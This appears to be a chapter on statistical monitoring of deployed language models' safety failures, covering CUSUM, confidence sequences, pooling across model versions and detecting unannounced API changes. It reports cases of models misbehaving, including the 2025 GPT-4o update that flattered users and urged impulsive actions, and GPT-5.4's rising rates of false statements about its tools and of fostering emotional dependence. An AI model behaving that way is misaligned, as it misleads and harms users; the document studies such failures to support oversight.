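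The published values are 6.0% for a policy area with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% for one with 100,000, and 5.0% for one with 10,000. The area with the fewest labels has the best value because the areas also differ in how common violations are and how well the risk score identifies them. A uniform sample would need about 900 violations a day to detect a change of 5%. With the invented model's five failures a day, the formula gives 67%, or 79% after allowing for the greater noise at the higher rate.

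Dobi and colleagues call the formula a best case, since correlated days make the averages noisier, and they check the values against past data. Pinterest also uses the smallest detectable change as its alert threshold and pages a staff member when a weekly shift exceeds it. This threshold is 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the test behind the formula, which lowers the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison from 5% to about 0.5%. But a real change of exactly that size would trigger the alert only half the time.

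### Checking every day

If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the developer runs it, and the developer runs it on independent data each day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

In glide's 50-week simulation, the true hallucination rate stayed below the alarm threshold of 30%, but computing a new confidence interval each week still produced four false alarms, in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50.

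Overlapping windows lower the chance of at least one false alarm because consecutive tests share most of their data. If the developer compares a seven-day estimate with a known baseline every day, the chance of a false alarm within 30 days is a little over 40%, down from 79% with independent tests. The average number of days in alarm is still 1.5, but those days tend to be consecutive. Over a year, at least one false alarm is almost certain.

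The developer could divide the 5% equally among the planned checks, which is called the Bonferroni correction. For 30 checks, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors. That threshold is stricter than necessary when the windows overlap. The method also requires the developer to fix the number of checks in advance, but monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, gave each later check a smaller share of the allowed error probability, so that the total stays within the limit however many checks are run. The resulting bounds were wider at every sample size than those from the confidence sequences described below.

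The average run length, which is the average time until the first false alarm, is a more useful measure for monitoring without an end date. Running a fresh test at the 5% level every day gives an average run length of 20 days. Research on single conversations uses a false alarm rate instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines this rate as the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags, so it can't be compared directly with a run length in days.

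### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small pieces of evidence for a change and resets to zero whenever the total points the other way. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection, and hospitals later used it to monitor surgeons' results.

The developer first chooses two rates, the normal one and a higher one worth detecting. Here they are 50 and 100 per 100,000, or 5 and 10 failures a day. The evidence from a day with *K* failures is the logarithm of how much more likely that count is at the higher rate:

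*K* × log(10/5) − (10 − 5) = 0.69*K* − 5.

Dividing by 0.69 gives *K* − 7.2. So each failure adds one point to the score and each day subtracts about seven. The score can't go below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + *K* − 7).

At the normal failure rate, the score tends to fall by two points a day, but it can't go below zero. If the rate doubles, the score tends to rise by three points a day. In this invented example, the rate doubles at the start of day 4, and the alarm threshold is 7.

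| Day | Failures | Failures − 7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | +5 | 8 (alarm) |

The alarm comes from the failures accumulated over the three days after the change. None of those days would be alarming on its own, because even at the normal rate, a day with 12 or more failures comes about once in six months.

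At the normal failure rate, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 350 days. If the failure rate doubles, the rule takes about three days on average to detect the change. The table compares it with moving windows whose thresholds give about the same number of false alarms, assuming that the developer knows the normal rate.

| Method | Average delay after a doubling |
|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3 days |
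| 7-day window, checked daily | about 3½ days |
| 28-day window, checked daily | about 5 days |
| Separate 7-day windows, checked weekly | about 6 days |

CUSUM's advantage over the seven-day window is small because seven days happens to suit a doubling at this rate, which the developer would have to know in advance. *Univariate and Multivariate Surveillance Methods for Detecting Increases in Incidence Rates*, a dissertation on disease surveillance, also found that CUSUM tended to detect increases better than a moving window.

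No rule can do much better than CUSUM. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) summarises the theory. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that, for long run lengths, the worst-case average delay can't be much shorter than

log(average run length) / *D*,

where *D* is the average evidence per day after the change. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM achieves the best possible delay. In the example, *D* is 10 × 0.69 − 5, or 1.93, so the formula gives log(350)/1.93, or three days.

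The formula also shows that making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Extending the run length from one year to ten adds about 1.2 days. Small changes take much longer to detect, because *D* shrinks roughly with the square of the change. If the failure rate rises by half, the formula gives a delay of 11 days. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports the same pattern for a CUSUM that monitors the accuracy of companies serving open-weight language models. It uses a window of 200 labelled answers to decide whether a provider is acceptable, then uses CUSUM to detect later declines.

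CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the normal rate. If the true rate in the example had always been 60 per 100,000 instead of 50, false alarms would come about every 47 days. The formula for the evidence also has to fit the data. The US CDC warns against treating small counts as normally distributed. In simulations with fewer than two expected cases per period, a CUSUM designed for a run length of 500 nearly always had a much shorter run length, sometimes under 100. OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.4 traffic had about two unsafe self-harm responses a day, close to that range.

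*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how quickly detectors can identify the point within a response where a language model starts to make things up. A CUSUM based on normal distributions took 41 tokens to detect the change, while one that learned its evidence scores from data took 11 to 13. A simpler detector that judged each token separately took 31 at the same false alarm rate as the learned CUSUM. The learned CUSUM's delay was measured only on the hallucinations it caught, so a reader also needs to know how many it missed.

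A developer who doesn't trust the formulas can set the threshold from past data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran CUSUM and four other detectors on stretches of conversation without a change, then chose the most sensitive threshold that kept false alarms within a set limit. A developer would need a long stable history to do this for a daily failure rate. If the target is one false alarm a year on average, a year of data contains only about one.

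### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each new result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The developer can therefore check it after every turn and stop at any time without weakening that guarantee.

The guarantee can be explained with a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the failure rate is above 50 per 100,000. Each day in the example, the gambler's money is multiplied by 2^*K* × e⁻⁵, the likelihood ratio that CUSUM uses in logarithmic form. If the rate is 50, the bets are fair and the gambler's average money stays at one dollar, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence against a rate of 50 at the 5% level, however many times the developer has checked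 the data. A confidence sequence contains the rates that this kind of test has not yet rejected.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. One common type extends about 3.0 standard errors on each side at the sample size it is tuned for, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. After 100 failures, the margin is therefore about 30% of the rate instead of 20%. The developer needs about 2.4 times as many samples to get the ordinary margin. Away from the tuned sample size, the margin measured in standard errors grows slowly, reaching about 3.2 with ten times as many samples.

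Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one with a margin of

√( log(2 log₂(2*n*) / δ) / (2*n*) )

after *n* responses, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 100,000 responses and a δ of 5%, the margin is 573 per 100,000. The same kind of bound for a single check would give 429, so repeated checking adds only a third. Both are useless for a rate of 50 per 100,000, where an ordinary interval has a margin of 14. They allow for the largest variance that a yes-or-no result can have, which occurs at a rate of 50%. A developer monitoring rare failures needs a sequence that adapts to the much smaller actual variance.

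Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect a rise in a deployed model's error rate. They calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate before deployment and a continually updated lower limit on the average error rate since. Their method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, which lets the developer ignore changes too small to matter.

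An average since deployment responds slowly after a long good period. The gambler's balance does too, because the gambler loses money on every normal day. After 100 normal days in the example, the gambler would need about 80 days at the doubled rate to get back to one dollar. CUSUM avoids this by resetting at zero, but it has no guarantee against ever raising a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a compromise, in which the developer starts a new test at every check and raises an alarm when any test detects a change. If each test has a false alarm chance of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ checks. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 checks, and a daily monitor needs a δ of about 0.3% to guarantee an average run length of a year.

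A monitor that never resets can still work when the model is replaced. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested this by replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one while keeping a single gambler's score running. When the error rate stayed at the permitted level, at most 2.5% of runs gave an alarm, within the 5% limit. When the data shifted harmfully, 92.5% to 95.5% of runs gave an alarm after the replacement.

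### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Human labels are often too scarce to raise an alarm quickly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas with prediction-powered inference. At each step, the confidence sequence uses the automated grader's estimate, corrected with a few human labels. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the grader is, provided the labelled and unlabelled responses are random samples from the same traffic.

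For their main test on a language model, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B as it answered questions from several public benchmarks. At each step, one response had a true label and 15 had only labels from another model. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model had answered wrongly. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500 when it used both kinds of label, and at about step 530 when it used true labels alone.

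The automated grader shortened the delay of 250 steps by about 30, and a better grader shortened it more. With a version that continually adjusts how much it relies on the grader, the average alarm came at step 509 using Qwen2.5-VL-3B and at step 450 using GPT-4.1. When that reliance was fixed, the alarms came at steps 528 and 461. Relying on a poor grader can lengthen the delay, because the corrected estimates can range more widely than the true labels and the confidence sequence has to allow for that.

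The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much higher than the usual 5%. Its errors were also common enough to detect with one true label per step. Rare safety failures would still need far more human labels.

Averaging over the whole period caused the delay from step 200 to step 280. If the added questions raised the error rate all at once, the same change after 2,000 good steps would take about 800 steps to push the average past the limit.

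In glide's version of the method, the simulated hallucination rate began to climb after week 15 and first exceeded the 30% threshold in week 18. The monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. Repeated ordinary intervals first raised an alarm in week 10, before the climb began. Neither result is good for a developer who wants to know the current rate, and a CUSUM or a monitor that restarts regularly would work better.

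### One severe failure

Some failures are serious enough to act on after a single case. If a model gives a user working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, the developer can look for similar conversations and block the method that produced the response without first estimating the failure rate. A person should confirm the case before the developer acts, since most flags for such a rare failure may be the grader's mistakes.

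One case can also be statistical evidence. Suppose a developer tolerates at most one failure of a certain kind in 100 million turns. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 turns has only a 0.7% chance of containing a failure. A single confirmed failure therefore suggests that the true rate is higher than the developer accepted. It is unclear how much higher, because the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about one failure in 28 million turns to one in 126,000.

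The same trigger would be useless for more common failures. At a rate of 3.7 failures per 100,000 turns, a developer grading 50,000 turns a day would find a case on most days. Each case may still deserve its own response, but the developer can tell whether the model has become worse only by counting the cases.

Between these extremes, the developer can set the run length by weighing the effort wasted on a false alarm against the harm done during a delay in detection. For a serious failure whose first review takes little effort, one false alarm a month may be acceptable. In the CUSUM example, shortening the run length from 350 days to 30 would reduce the delay in detecting a doubled failure rate from three days to about two. For a minor failure, such as needless requests for confirmation, the developer might prefer a run length of several years.

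The first response can also be proportionate. Xie's options include an audit, human review, recalibration, switching to a fallback and suspending one feature. At Pinterest, experts study widely viewed violations that recur in consecutive daily samples. They decide whether each violation reflects an unclear policy, a new threat or a grader error, because each cause calls for a different remedy.

### Many categories at once

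OpenAI tracks 20 categories of failure. If a developer ran an independent 5% test on each of 20 categories, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% at each check. Twenty CUSUMs, each with a run length of 350 days, would together give a false alarm about every two and a half weeks.

To get back to one false alarm a year overall, each category needs a run length of about 20 years. In the example, this adds about a day and a half to the delay in detecting a doubling of the failure rate. The added delay is longer for rarer failures because each day brings less evidence. For a failure that the grader finds twice a day, the delay rises from about eight days to about twelve.

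The developer can divide the false alarms unequally. It could allow half of them to the few most serious categories, which would then have shorter delays, and divide the rest among the others. Because the categories overlap, some alarms will occur at the same time. This doesn't break the overall limit, but the developer shouldn't count those alarms as separate confirmations.

The number of tests grows quickly if the developer also splits the results by country, language or product. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows how large that number can become, although the researchers looked for any change in a model's output, not for safety failures. They checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, which came to over 500,000 checks. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have given more than 25,000 false alarms. They used a stricter rule and found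 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, so the researchers could not confirm those alarms.

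## Which model version a pooled estimate describes

When a developer releases a new model, the moving window contains responses from both the old version and the new one until the old samples leave. The pooled rate is then an average of the versions' failure rates, weighted by the version mix. If version *v* produced a share *w*ᵥ of the samples and fails at a rate of θᵥ, the pooled rate is on average

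Σ *w*ᵥ θᵥ,

where the shares add up to 1. For hateful content, Williams and colleagues measured 38.0 failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1 and 17.8 for GPT-5.2. A window with equal numbers of turns from each would give

0.5 × 38.0 + 0.5 × 17.8 = 27.9,

a rate that neither version had.

The developer can't work backwards from the pooled rate alone. An equal mix would also give 27.9 if both versions failed at that rate, or if one failed at 55.8 and the other never failed. When one version produced only a small share of the samples, the pooled rate reveals very little about it. These pairs of rates all give a pooled rate of 20 per 100,000 when the new version produced 10% of the samples:

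| Old version | New version |
|---|---|
| 22.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 18 | 38 |
| 15 | 65 |

A developer who knew the old version's rate from before the release could calculate the new version's rate from the pooled estimate. With this mix, though, an error of 2 per 100,000 in the old rate would shift the calculated rate by 18 per 100,000.

The pooled rate can also change when no version does. GPT-5.4's rate for hateful content was 39.0. If its share of a window that also included GPT-5.2 grew from 10% to 60%, the pooled rate would rise from 19.9 to 30.5. The pooled rate could rise even if both versions improved, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If GPT-5.2's rate fell to 16 and GPT-5.4's to 36 during the same period, the pooled rate would still rise by 40%, to 28. Users would encounter more failures, but an engineer looking for a version that had got worse wouldn't find one.

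### A narrow interval around a mixed rate

Pooling makes an estimate look more precise, even when it describes the wrong thing. In this example, the sample sizes and counts are invented, but the rates are close to OpenAI's for hateful content:

| Sample | Turns | Failures | Rate per 100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 200,000 | 36 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20,000 | 8 | 40 | 14 |
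| Pooled | 220,000 | 44 | 20 | 3 |

The pooled 95% interval runs from about 14 to 26, which is a sound estimate for a mixture that is 91% GPT-5.2. But if the developer has just moved every user to GPT-5.4, the rate users now face is about twice the estimate. Adding more GPT-5.2 turns would narrow the interval and move it further from GPT-5.4's rate.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for GPT-5.4 alone runs from 17 to 79. It is too wide to show whether the new version is worse, but it doesn't rule out the true rate.

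The developer could test for a difference before pooling. GPT-5.4 produced one-eleventh of the turns. If the versions had the same failure rate, it would produce about four of the 44 failures on average, and eight or more about 4% of the time, so these counts are moderate evidence of a difference. With only 2,000 turns from GPT-5.4, the grader would probably find one failure or none, even with a doubled failure rate. When the new sample is small, a test that finds no difference is therefore a poor reason to pool.

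### How much failure rates differ between versions

Williams and colleagues report production rates for nine kinds of disallowed content under four successive versions. The rates are failures per 100,000 turns:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
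| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Pooling the first three versions would have introduced little error for self-harm. Their rates differ by less than the standard error of a single version's sample, and the pooled sample would have given a more precise estimate. The rate for hateful content, however, changed by more than a factor of two at every release, alternating between increases and decreases.

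The case for pooling is that many failure rates hardly change between versions. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, the OpenAI researchers registered a prediction that their replay forecasts would be more accurate than a baseline that assumes each rate is unchanged from the previous version. The results didn't support this. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two-thirds of the time (*p* = 0.66). When the old rate predicts the new one that well, old samples can add precision with little added bias.

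This evidence is weaker than it looks. The score gives most weight to common failures, and replay would have had the better average without one category, fabricated facts. The old-rate baseline also benefited from replay's own errors, so its success doesn't show that the versions were alike. Failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories. Replay came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of those 11, but in only three of the other nine.

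The case against pooling is that it understates changes in failure rates, and the categories that change are the ones a developer most needs to see. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model made false statements about its tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 turns, and the rate at which it encouraged users to depend on it emotionally rose from 12.6 to 32.1. Seven of the 11 large changes were increases. If a failure rate triples, the pooled rate only doubles when half the turns come from the new version, and it rises by only a fifth when 10% do.

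Sampling error can't explain all of these changes, since the difference in hateful content between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is more than five standard errors. Changes in users or system prompts may have contributed, but the old samples would still give a poor estimate of the new rate.

A developer could decide separately for each category whether to pool samples across versions, pooling those whose failure rates have been stable. However, four versions give only three changes per category from which to judge stability.

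### How versions get into the same window

Even after a clean switch, the window contains both versions for a while, and a gradual rollout extends the overlap. Suppose a developer gives a new version to 1% of users for two days, 10% for the next two, 50% for the next two, and then everyone. At the end of the sixth day, half of the traffic goes to the new version, but it has produced only 17% of the turns in a seven-day window with equal daily samples. With OpenAI's rates for hateful content, the pooled estimate would be 21.5 per 100,000, while the new version's failure rate is 39.0.

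A gradual rollout is supposed to let the developer stop before everyone has the new version. Uniform sampling gives the developer little evidence for that decision. If it grades 50,000 turns a day, only 500 come from the new version in the first stage, and it would find one hateful response among them every five days on average. Grading 25,000 turns from each version would find about ten a day from the new one. The developer could still calculate the rate over all traffic by weighting each version by its share of traffic, as in any stratified sample.

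Some products also send requests to different models all the time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that detect restricted biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and pass them to a less capable model, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some risky requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also go to a less capable model, so one conversation can contain answers from two models. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, for companies that build on the model, lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A failure rate for "Fable 5" may therefore be based partly on answers from other models.

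This kind of routing makes even separate estimates hard to compare, because the fallback model gets the riskiest requests. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests a day, and its classifier sends 10,000 risky ones to the fallback. The main model would have failed on 5% of those, but the fallback fails on 3%. The main model fails on 100 of the other 990,000. On the requests each model answers, the failure rate is about 10 per 100,000 for the main model and 3,000 per 100,000 for the fallback. The fallback's rate is about 300 times higher, although it is safer than the main model on the requests it gets. The developer needs to record both the model the user asked for and the model that answered.

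Outsiders often can't identify which model produced each response in a pooled sample. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered under the Fable 5 name. The share of prompts that went to a fallback model varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench, so a ProgramBench score would have described the fallback model instead of Fable 5.

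A name can also point to a model that changes. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, other companies can use a current ChatGPT model through the name "chat-latest", and OpenAI will regularly update the version behind it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an update on 24 June, when the name pointed to the latest "Instant" model, and another on 7 October, when OpenAI described it as the latest model for paying ChatGPT users. Pooling results for "chat-latest" from the start of June to the end of October would therefore mix at least three versions. OpenAI recommends other models for companies that run products on its API.

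In all of these cases, versions have boundaries. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights would change continually as they learned from users. Such a model would have no natural boundary between versions, so a label could record only the time of each response. According to the article, frontier models do not yet learn this way at scale.

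### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
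- Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback reached free users first, so for some hours the version a person used depended on whether they paid. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announcing on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

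A seven-day window ending on 29 April would have included the old version, the update with its original system prompt (for roughly three of the seven days), the update with a revised prompt, and the restored version. Even a window restricted to the new weights would have mixed the two system prompts, and OpenAI wrote the revised one to suppress the failure.

Separating the versions would not have been enough, because measuring each version's failure rate also requires a grader with a rule for identifying the failure. OpenAI had already compared the update with the old version in a small trial, and users seemed to like the update. The trial measured approval through signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which flattery can increase. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

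OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, all under the same name. An outside researcher who pooled a year of results for "GPT-4o" would have averaged over several versions of the model.

### Faults in serving Claude

A model's responses can change while its weights stay the same if the software or hardware running it malfunctions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the general quality of Claude's responses in August and September 2025. Anthropic published no safety failure rates for these faults.

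The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

The second fault began on 25 August. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some users who asked questions in English saw Thai characters in the answer. The third, introduced the same week, came from a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip. This fault sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. Sonnet 4 had the first two faults at the same time, so its traffic contained responses affected by neither, one or both.

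The first fault would not have shown up in a pooled estimate because it affected so few requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure normally occurs in 50 of 100,000 turns and that misrouting triples its rate. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the pooled rate rises only to 50.8 per 100,000. By the formula for comparing two windows, detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 124 million graded turns in each window. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 16,000 turns from each. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the pooled rate would have been 66 per 100,000, but the peak lasted only an hour.

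The mix also differed between users and platforms. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tend to go to the same server, so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during the period. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 through Google would have seen almost no degradation, while many of Anthropic's direct customers were getting worse answers from a model with the same name.

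Anthropic gives several reasons why it took weeks to find the faults. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Those evaluations would also need to record which server answered, because grouping responses by model weights alone would have mixed all the affected responses with the normal ones.

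### Keeping the versions apart

The most useful remedy is to attach a version label to every sample. The label has to come from the server that generated the response, since the name in the request may be wrong, and it should also identify the system prompt, filters, serving software and hardware. Storing this information takes little space, though engineers have to pass it through every system between the server and the grader. If the developer doesn't record it when the response is generated, it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

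Detailed labels create many small groups. Three sets of weights, two system prompts and three types of hardware make 18 combinations. If a sample of 220,000 turns splits evenly between them, each group has about 12,000 turns. At a rate of 20 failures per 100,000 turns, each group would have two or three failures. A developer can store all the labels but estimate rates for larger groups, such as one per set of weights, and split those groups further when it investigates a change.

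Estimating each version's failure rate separately avoids mixing versions, but the estimates have wider intervals and take longer to become useful. It also produces more alarms, because 20 categories and three versions require 60 tests. During a rollout, the developer can recover some of the lost precision by grading more turns from the new version.

Restarting the window at each release has a similar drawback. At the 50,000 graded turns a day in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sample, the developer would find about 20 hateful responses on the first day, enough for a relative standard error of 23%. For unsafe responses about self-harm, reaching a relative standard error of 20% would take about two weeks. Frequent releases make this worse, because a 28-day window might barely fill before the developer has to restart it. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.1, for example, covers the 28 days from 12 November to 9 December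 2025, and its sample for GPT-5.2 begins two days later. A gradual rollout also has no single release date. Restarting when it begins leaves turns from the old version in the window, while restarting when it ends discards the earliest turns from the new one.

A fixed measurement period makes versions easier to compare. Williams and colleagues registered a period for GPT-5.4 that ran from day 7 to day 21 after release, so they couldn't choose convenient dates after seeing the results. Skipping the first week also avoids the days when the version mix may still be changing and people may be trying out the new model. However, starting later delays the estimate and can miss a short-lived version entirely. OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within a week, so a period starting on day 7 would have contained none of its responses. A developer who uses a fixed period for comparisons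 therefore still needs a separate estimate for the first days. Williams and colleagues' samples from earlier versions cover different lengths of time, which makes those versions' rates less comparable with GPT-5.4's.

### Giving old data less weight

Between keeping all the old samples and discarding them, the developer can count each one as a fraction of a new one. If *a* is the weight of an old turn, the estimate is

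(*a* × old failures + new failures) / (*a* × old turns + new turns).

In the invented example above, giving the old sample a weight of 0.1 yields (3.6 + 8) / (20,000 + 20,000), or 29 per 100,000. The two samples then count equally, so the result is halfway between the old version's rate of 18 and the new version's 40. Its standard error is 7 per 100,000, half that of the estimate from the new sample alone.

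Whether pooling in old data helps depends on how much the new version differs from the old. The table shows the typical error in the estimate of the new version's rate, including sampling error and bias from the old data. The old version's true rate is 17.8 in both cases.

| Estimate | Typical error if the new rate is also 17.8 | Typical error if the new rate is 39.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 2.8 | 19.5 |
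| Weight of 0.1 on old data | 4.9 | 12.8 |
| New version alone | 9.4 | 14.0 |

The weight of 0.1 limits the bias in both cases. Even after the rate has doubled, the biased estimate has a slightly smaller typical error than an estimate from the new version's sample alone, because 20,000 turns contain so few failures. But a developer who releases a worse model would tend to report a rate that is too low, and the standard error of 7 doesn't include that bias.

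The best weight balances the two sources of error. Let λ be the old version's share of the combined estimate, *V*ₒ and *V*ₙ the variances of the old and new estimates, and *d* the difference between the true rates. The expected squared error is

λ²(*V*ₒ + *d*²) + (1 − λ)²*V*ₙ,

which is smallest when

λ = *V*ₙ / (*V*ₙ + *V*ₒ + *d*²).

If the versions have the same rate, *d* is 0 and the formula gives 91% in the example, the same as ordinary pooling. If the new rate is 39.0, the formula gives about 30%, or a weight of 0.04 on each old turn. The developer doesn't know *d*, but it can look at how much the rate changed at earlier releases. OpenAI's earlier releases would justify a small weight for hateful content and a much larger one for self-harm.

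As new samples arrive, the old ones affect the estimate less. Once the example contains 200,000 new turns, the old version's turns, weighted at 0.1 each, make up 9% of the total weight. The developer can then drop the old data without much loss.

### Detecting unannounced changes from outside

Researchers and customers who use a model through an API can't see a version label, but they can check whether the model's output has changed. One way is to repeat a large benchmark, but this is expensive. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

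The paper's own method sends the prompt "x" every hour, asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of the leading candidates for that token. These numbers fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares their averages over consecutive groups of 24 requests. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on five open models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of further training.

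The researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, and seven of the ten providers had at least one. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes. The researchers watched the services for a combined 42.8 years, which works out to 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. At that rate, about one 28-day window in 15 would contain one. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, though.

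Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only the ordinary output. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first output tokens are almost exactly equally likely.

Border inputs work best at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses among tokens. If two tokens have scores that differ by δ and the temperature is *T*, the model chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

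1 / (1 + e^(−δ/*T*)).

When two tokens have equal scores, each has a 50% chance at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the model moves the scores apart by 0.05. The favoured token's chance rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. At the lower temperature, a model that gave each of two answers about half the time now almost always gives the same one.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and kept those that produced different answers. They then sampled each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. For daily monitoring, they used up to five prompts with three new samples each. Three samples of a single prompt aren't enough, because a prompt with two equally likely tokens gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. With five such independent prompts, all five would give identical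 answers only about one time in 1,000.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the difference from the reference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four. One provider, Together AI, recorded one of the eight in its public changelog. On 29 January, it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes, in DeepSeek models at other providers, may have been similar substitutions.

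Eight changes among 53 services in 23 days amount to about 2.4 changes per service per year, nearly three times the rate from log probabilities. The researchers had chosen relatively cheap services, which may change more often, and the two methods differ in sensitivity. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for AI services in general.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs locally. The test ranks the service's responses among responses from the local copy. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The queries are hard to distinguish from ordinary use, so a provider can't easily recognise them and send them to the genuine model. The method can reveal that a service was different from the start, but it requires the original weights,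 so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.4.

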